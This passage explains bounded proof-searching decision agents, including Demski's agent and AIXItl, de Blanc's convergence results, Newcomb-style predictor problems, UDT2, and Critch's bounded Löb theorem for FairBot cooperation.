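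Demski's agent avoids that result if programs that never return get the minimum utility. Its lower bounds are then correct for all those programs without any proof that they run forever. As T grows, each action's bound approaches its true expected utility, as long as S can prove what the action leads to in every program that returns. Nobody can determine in general how much of the remaining weight belongs to programs that will still return, so the agent's choice may be much closer to the best action than the ε result can show.

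Another option is a language in which every program halts. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) uses models of computation with this property, such as typed lambda calculi. But no such language can express every program that halts, so the list of possible worlds is no longer complete.

### When the sum does not converge

If utilities have no upper limit, the infinite sum may have no value. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that chooses an input for an unknown function and gets utility from the output. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that agrees with its observations so far. De Blanc proved that a computable utility function must be bounded for every input to have a well-defined expected utility.

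The reason is that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Fix an input, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs returns for it. No computable function F stays above B forever. If one did, we could raise it by a constant so that it was above B everywhere, and then write a program that finds its own position p in the list and returns F(p). This would make B(p) at least F(p), a contradiction. The rest of the proof runs as follows:

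1. For each n, one of the first n programs returns B(n).
2. A mechanical procedure turns that program into a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed and gives a utility of at least B(n) in size.
3. Because the procedure is computable, there is a computable function g such that this hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/g(n).
4. B(n) is at least g(n) for infinitely many n. For each of these, probability times utility is at least 1 in size.
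5. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more can't converge.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. If a computable utility function of the agent's perceptions has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. Further observations don't help, since infinitely many of the troublesome hypotheses agree with any finite set of data.

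Suppose the time-limited agent's utilities are never negative but can be arbitrarily large. Every action then has infinite expected utility. The agent still halts and acts on its highest bound, and the first guarantee holds trivially, because an infinite expected utility is at least as high as any bound. Which action has the highest bound at time T depends on which enormous payoffs the search happens to reach first.

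Subtracting one action's expected utility from the other's, term by term, doesn't give a convergent series either. Programs whose output doesn't depend on the agent add the same amount to both, so their terms cancel. But the list also contains programs that return a huge number only if the agent takes a, and others that do so only if it takes b. By de Blanc's argument, infinitely many terms of the difference are at least 1 and infinitely many are at most −1.

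De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or care about something other than its perceptions, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply and convergence would depend on the utility function. It could also have an uncomputable utility function. For example, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence of perceptions has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest choice. It is also the easiest to combine with the ε result, although that result needs only a known limit on the total that unexamined worlds can add.

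### AIXItl

AIXItl, which is better known than Demski's agent, also acts on proven lower bounds under a time limit. It is a computable substitute for AIXI, with limits t on computing time and l on program length. Hutter outlined it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and described it in full in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007).

AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, where an environment program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ. AIXItl can't compute this expected reward, so it relies on candidate programs that estimate their own. In each cycle, a candidate outputs an action together with an estimate of the expected reward from following it from then on. Hutter calls a candidate a valid approximation if its estimate is never higher than the true value. AIXItl works like this:

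1. Go through all strings of a fixed length L and keep those that prove, in some formal system, that a particular candidate is a valid approximation.
2. Discard candidates longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining candidate on the history so far, for at most t steps. A candidate that doesn't finish gets an estimate of 0 and an arbitrary action.
4. Take the action of the candidate with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

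Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any candidate that is within the limits and has a proof of validity of length L or less. Each cycle takes time of order t·2ˡ, and the initial search through proofs takes time of order L²·2ᴸ. With l = 100, a cycle takes roughly 10³⁰ times as long as running a single candidate. Hutter notes that L is typically much larger than l, and with L = 1,000 the initial search takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

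Both agents assign a minimum value to whatever they haven't proved and choose the highest verified value. Demski's agent proves what its own action leads to, so it receives at least what it has proved. AIXItl instead proves what would happen if it kept following one candidate, but it may change candidates in the next cycle. Suppose candidate p correctly estimates 10 in the first cycle, with the whole reward due in the second. In the second cycle p estimates only 0, which is allowed because a valid approximation may be too low. Another candidate correctly estimates 1, so AIXItl follows that one and receives 1 instead of 10. Hutter's theorem is about estimates, so it doesn't exclude this. Hutter acknowledges a related weakness, that one candidate may be unable to continue a strategy that another has begun, as in the middle of a chess game.

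A candidate may also be valid but have no short proof of its validity, or no proof at all. For example, suppose no reward can exceed 1, and a program searches for a contradiction in PA and estimates a reward of 2 if it finds one. The program never overestimates, because its search never finishes, but PA can't prove this. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a prior aimed at AIXItl using a program that would estimate 2 if it ever halted. Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and its formal system "another point of failure". A nearly optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, so one can run the approximation for a limited time and act on the result. According to the thesis, this method converges to AIXI as the time limit grows, but AIXItl does not. Hutter had expected AIXItl to converge "in some sense".

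Leike's criticism doesn't apply in the same way to Demski's agent. AIXI doesn't need proofs because Hutter's model separates the agent from its environment. The two are machines that exchange actions and observations on shared tapes, and each has a private work tape that the other can't read. To evaluate a policy, one connects it to an environment program and runs both. Demski's agent has no such interface with its environment, so it needs proofs.

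The separation matters in Newcomb's problem. AIXItl is computable, so an environment program could contain a full copy of it as the predictor. But a candidate's value is what it would earn in that program, and the copy's output stays the same whichever candidate AIXItl is evaluating. If the program fills the closed box before reading the action, taking both boxes always earns 1,000 more. AIXItl would take the closed box alone only if it gave enough weight to other programs, in which the million depends on the action it sends.

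## How long to search

Demski's agent has one limit to choose, T, whereas AIXItl has three (running time, program length and proof length). Choosing T is the main practical decision in using the method. If T is too small, the agent acts before it finds the honest proof for its best action. A larger T takes more computing time and can also lower the payoff in worlds where another program reasons about the agent.

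### What an honest proof costs

An honest proof ends in a statement about A() and U(), so it has to contain the text of both programs. It also has to show how the world program gets from the action to the utility. If U() does a long calculation, the obvious proof lists its full state after every step. A comment under *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that this state can grow with each step, so a proof covering n steps takes at least about n² symbols. A calculation of 1,000 steps would then add about a million symbols. A general argument is sometimes far shorter. For example, if U() adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, S can prove the total by induction in a few lines.

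Proof length also depends on notation. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) measures proofs in characters and uses a formal system with binary numerals and abbreviations, so a long program text needs to appear only once in a proof.

Checking a proof is quick, but the agent finds proofs by going through all strings of symbols. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes the same problem for any task whose solutions a program can check. Trying every candidate always succeeds eventually, but it takes time exponential in the length of the solution. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need 300 million years. The statement A()=1 → U()≥1000000 already has 17 symbols, even with A and U as abbreviations for the two programs. Finding an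 honest proof of 10,000 symbols would take about 10^17,000 steps. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast would reach proofs less than two symbols longer.

Slepnev called the search "completely impractical" in the comments under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He suggested that a more realistic agent might be a "listener", which accepts proofs from elsewhere, such as game theory books. A skilled theorem prover could also replace the enumeration. Either agent would still receive at least the highest utility it had proved. But it might miss some of the honest proofs and could lose the implicit chicken rule, which relies on the search covering every proof up to some length.

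### Can the agent set its own limit?

The limit is the "magic constant" that Slepnev complained about in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. No computable rule can find a sufficient limit for every world program. Suppose action 1 yields utility 5, while action 2 runs some program e and yields 10 once e halts. If a computable rule always set a limit long enough for the agent to find the honest proof whenever there is one, the agent would take action 2 if e halts and action 1 if it doesn't. We could then tell from its choice whether e halts, so the rule would solve the halting problem.

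Nesov's intervals address the worry that time may run out too soon. They let an agent stop searching by itself, but only if it has a chicken rule and no two actions tie for best. In the discussion under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev suggested trying to remove the time limit from Karl's agent as well.

Seven weeks later, in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev published an agent that sets its own limit:

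1. Search for theorems of the form A()=a → U()=u until there is one for each action. Let L be the length of the longest of their proofs.
2. Check all proofs of up to f(L) symbols, where f(L) = 10^L. If one of them proves A()≠a for some action a, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose step 1 found a spurious proof of 4,000 symbols that action 2 yields 0. Step 2 would then cover proofs of up to 10^4,000 symbols. The genuine proof that action 2 yields 10 is much shorter than that, and together the two proofs show that A()≠2. The agent would therefore take action 2 after S had proved that it doesn't. This is impossible if S is sound, so step 1 can't have found the spurious proof.

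A reader asked why f(L) = L+1 wouldn't be enough. The reply was that it should work in practice, and the fast growth was more for "psychological reassurance" and to make the agent easier to analyse. Another comment gave a better reason for the fast growth, which is that with f(L) = L+1, a spurious proof of L symbols could exist alongside an honest one of L+10, and such a small difference in length is no reason to trust the shorter proof.

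This agent's code still contains an arbitrary choice, the function f instead of the number T. Slepnev expected the agent to fail if an honest proof was more than exponentially longer than a spurious one, although he hadn't found an example. A world like the one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where a long calculation lengthens the honest proof but not the spurious one, seems likely to be one. The agent also searches forever if S proves nothing about one of its actions. The argument that the agent chooses well depends on the text of each world program, so the argument may fail for an equivalent program written differently.

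### Doubling the limit

Another way to avoid choosing T is to search for 1,000 steps, then 2,000, then 4,000, and so on. All the rounds together take less than twice as long as the last one. If the honest proof takes t steps to reach, the agent finds it within a total of 4t steps, without needing an estimate of t.

The agent still has to decide when to stop. It might stop when the record no longer changes, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols, each doubling of the search time extends the length of the proofs it can check by less than a fifth of a symbol. If the record stays the same through 500 doublings, the agent learns only that allowing proofs about 88 symbols longer gives no better bound.

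The agent might instead stop once it has proved that U() can't exceed its highest recorded bound. This is dangerous, because in the 5-and-10 problem U()≤5 is true if the agent takes the 5. An agent that stops as soon as it proves U()≤5 could take the 5 because of that proof, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof could then exist. An agent that acts on a proof that one action is best can fail in the same way.

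Using a limit on utility that the designer knows in advance is safer. If no world can yield more than 1,000,000, an agent can stop once it has proved that some action yields 1,000,000. Without a known limit, every stopping rule that always halts is wrong in some case, by the g(e) argument.

Restarting the agent by hand with a larger T also changes the program, so theorems about the old version may not hold for the new one. In Newcomb's problem, the honest derivations still hold if the predictor also runs the new version, because they don't use the agent's code.

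### An agent that outlasts its predictor

The predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent, so it needs at least as much computing time as the agent does. Gary Drescher, who took part in the same decision theory discussions, reversed this in the "agent simulates predictor" problem. The predictor has too little time to run the agent and has to rely on general reasoning about it, but the agent has enough time to run the predictor to the end. Once the agent has worked out the prediction, it can prove what each action pays:

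| Prediction | Closed box alone | Both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed box alone | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | 0 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays 1,000 more in each row, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, because any agent that works out the prediction and then compares payoffs will take both. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. An agent with too little time to work out the prediction might have received 1,000,000.

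The time-limited agent can lose the million even if it never works out the prediction. Suppose the predictor searches for a proof in S that A()=1, up to a length of 50,000 symbols, and fills the closed box if it finds one, while the agent searches all proofs of up to 100,000 symbols. Because of the implicit chicken rule, any proof in S that the agent avoids an action must be at least about 93,000 symbols long. A proof of A()=1 would also show that the agent avoids action 2, so the predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty. The agent finds a short proof that taking both boxes pays at least 1,000, so it takes both and gets 1,000.

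Now suppose the agent stops at proofs of 20,000 symbols, which takes about 10^34,000 steps, and the predictor checks proofs of up to 10^100,000 symbols, more than enough to write out the agent's whole run. From the time limit in the agent's code, S can prove that if A()=1, then a trace of the run proves it and the predictor will find a proof. So S proves A()=1 → U()≥1000000. If this proof is short enough for the agent to find, the agent takes only the closed box and receives the million. For predictors between these two extremes, the result depends on whether S can prove what the agent will do by an argument much shorter than a trace.

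A predictor can get around the chicken rule by using stronger axioms. In Slepnev's version of the problem, the predictor has an axiom that the agent's formal system is consistent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* uses ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. The agent loses when it searches PA proofs without a limit and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to some length N. PA can prove what the predictor outputs, so whatever the prediction is, the agent finds that taking both boxes pays more. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor predicts that the agent will take both boxes, and the agent gets 1,000.

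If the agent instead searches for ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches for PA proofs without a limit, the agent receives 1,000,000. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes only the closed box exactly when PA proves that it does, so the agent can prove that taking only the closed box pays 1,000,000.

A commenter defended taking both boxes in the losing case, arguing that the agent's formal system doesn't prove that the predictor's is consistent. But the commenter still found it worrying that PA proves a payoff of 0 for taking only the closed box and doesn't also prove a payoff of 1,000,000.

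### Predictors with a step limit

In April 2010, Wei Dai described two related problems, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In one, the predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts "closed box alone" only if the simulation returns that answer in that time. The agent has 10^200 free steps for its actual decision.

If the time-limited agent uses all 10^100 steps, the simulation never finishes. S can prove this from the agent's code, so the agent knows that the closed box is empty and takes both boxes for 1,000. If T is below 10^100, the simulation finishes, but even 10^100 steps are only enough to list all strings of 58 symbols, so the agent finds no proofs and takes its default action. If the default is to take only the closed box, the agent gets the million by luck.

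A predictor with a limit of 10^20,000 steps would give the agent enough time to find an honest proof of 10,000 symbols, provided that the limit has a short description. But if the limit N is a number with 20,000 random digits, the world program has to contain all of that information. Even written as compactly as possible with all 50 symbols, N takes up about 11,800 symbols, and listing all strings of that length takes about N steps. Any proof about the world program is longer still, so the predictor runs out of steps before the agent reaches one, and the agent can't win by proof whatever the value of T.

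In Dai's other problem, the agent has to be unpredictable. It chooses one of a million boxes. The predictor has already run for 10^100 steps to predict the choice, using any shortcuts it could find, and has put 1,000,000 dollars in every box except the predicted one. The agent has slightly more time, 10^100 + 10^50 steps, but doesn't have the predictor's code. A random choice would almost certainly win, but the agent gets nothing if the predictor predicted its choice correctly. In both problems, the payoff depends on both the decision and how easily another program can predict it.

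### Choosing when to stop

An agent could choose its running time along with its action. For the predictor with 10^100 steps, it would look for a theorem such as "if A()=1 and A() stops within 10^100 steps, then U()≥1000000". If it found one early enough, it could make both parts of the premise true by immediately taking only the closed box.

A Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with unequal time led Dai to a similar idea. Agent A has 10^100 steps. Agent B has 3^^^3, which is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. While B looks for the consequences of its actions, it is likely to prove what A will choose by simulating A. It then treats A's choice as fixed and defects. If A foresees this, it defects too, so with the payoffs used earlier, B's extra time leaves each agent with 1 instead of 2.

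In January 2011, Dai proposed UDT2, a theory in which the agent chooses which program to become and when. The agent interrupts its reasoning at regular intervals and estimates the consequences of becoming each possible program at that moment. One option is to think for another interval and then estimate again.

Agent A could then turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn into K within a set time. If B later proves that A has done this, B can also prove that A will defect unless B turns into K before the time runs out. Becoming K is then B's best choice, and B's ability to simulate A no longer does any harm.

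UDT2 would let an agent weigh further search against acting now, which T cannot do. But Dai didn't know how to state it precisely, and the proposal relies on a module that estimates the consequences of mathematical statements instead of proving them. When he reposted the idea, he wrote that he wasn't very happy with it. In 2011 Slepnev, apparently referring to the same proposal, said he hadn't found it very convincing but might have missed something.

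A reader raised the question by asking about problems where the payoff falls with every step of computing. The reader concluded that no single agent could be optimal in all of them, because a program written for one problem can skip the general reasoning and answer sooner.

A simple opponent can also gain from an agent's ability to predict it. In a bargaining game that Slepnev described, two players each ask for a whole number of dollars and get what they asked for if the total is at most 10. An agent that maximizes its payoff asks for 1 against the program "return 9", which gets 9 without any reasoning. A reader replied that asking for 1 is right unless someone chose that program because of how the agent would respond.

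### Copies and equivalent programs

An exact copy causes none of these difficulties. The agent cooperates with it in the Prisoner's Dilemma because S easily proves that their choices match. A program could also compare the two texts directly. IsMeBot, which Critch describes and the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, cooperates only with opponents whose text is identical to its own. If someone adds a comment to one of two IsMeBots, both defect. A proof search can still succeed after that change, because S can prove that the comment doesn't affect what the program returns.

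The search then also has to find the equivalence proof. If that proof adds 500 symbols to the honest proof, the agent needs about 10^850 times as many steps. Renaming variables may add fewer symbols, but an opponent written in another programming language could add far more, since S has to prove that the two languages produce the same result. Changing only T also makes a different program. The version with the larger T might find a proof that the other misses, so S has no quick way to prove that the two make the same choice.

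Partial copies are manageable if S can identify them. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A weighted list of worlds can represent this with two programs, weighted 0.8 and 0.2. Cooperating gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates once it has proved both figures. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

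### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Programs can cooperate without being equivalent if they look for a different kind of proof. FairBotₖ, Critch's version of FairBot, looks only for proofs of at most k characters. Two of them cooperate if k is large enough, as two DupocBots do, although they might seem bound to wait for each other until both searches run out. Critch writes that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome without hints got it wrong at first.

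The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't show this, because it puts no limit on the length of a proof. Critch's version does. Let □ₙφ mean that S has a proof of φ with at most n characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose S proves, for all k at once,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

If f grows fast enough, there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂.

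How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof S needs to verify one of its own proofs. Let ℰ(n) be a length sufficient for S to prove □ₙφ whenever φ has a proof of n characters. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of ℰ(c·log k). Critch expects ℰ(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers. If so, f only has to grow faster than log k, so k, √k and (log₂ k)² are all fast enough, but a fixed limit or 100·log₂ k is not. For k = 10^100, log₂ k is about 332 and its square is about 110,000.

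The logarithm comes from the space needed to write k. The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that f(k) outgrows ℰ(g(k)).
2. By self-reference, construct a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
3. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. S can verify it and derive p(k). For large k, the whole derivation takes fewer than f(k) characters, so p(k) is true by the assumption about f.
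4. Step 3 establishes ψ(k) for all large k at once, in a single proof of fixed length.
5. To get a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, S only has to insert that number, which takes about log k more characters. For large k the result is shorter than g(k), so p(k) follows from step 3.

For two FairBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) = k. S can prove from their code that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, they cooperate, so the theorem applies. However, the theorem doesn't give a value for k̂.

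Critch extends the result to different programs with different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates with it, and must search for longer proofs when the other's text is longer. For an opponent whose text has length ℓ, the extra search length G(ℓ) must exceed 6f(2^ℓ), for some function f(k) that grows fast enough for the theorem but more slowly than k. With f(k) = (log₂ k)², the bound is 6ℓ², or 6 million characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters. Two such programs cooperate once both their basic limits are large enough. These are limits on proof length, so searching through all strings still takes time exponential in them.

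Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, had sketched a similar argument in *AI cooperation in practice* for two programs that cooperate if they prove that their outputs are equal. The programs can have different limits and different formal systems, as long as both are strong enough. He later explained that the argument works because these programs never compare utilities. An agent that takes the highest proven utility does compare them, so if it proved outright that its opponent cooperates, it would record a utility of 3 for defecting and would defect.

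The agent can still cooperate with a FairBot that has a much higher limit. Suppose the agent stops at proofs of 20,000 symbols and FairBot at 10^100,000. S can prove that if the agent cooperates, FairBot will find a trace of the agent's run and cooperate too. If this proof is within the agent's limit, the agent records 2 for cooperating. It can't record 3 for defecting, because it would then defect and get 3, and FairBot would have cooperated because it proved a false statement, that the agent cooperates. So both cooperate and get 2. If FairBot stops at 50,000 symbols and the agent at 100,000, the implicit chicken rule keeps FairBot from finding a proof that the agent cooperates, and each gets 1.
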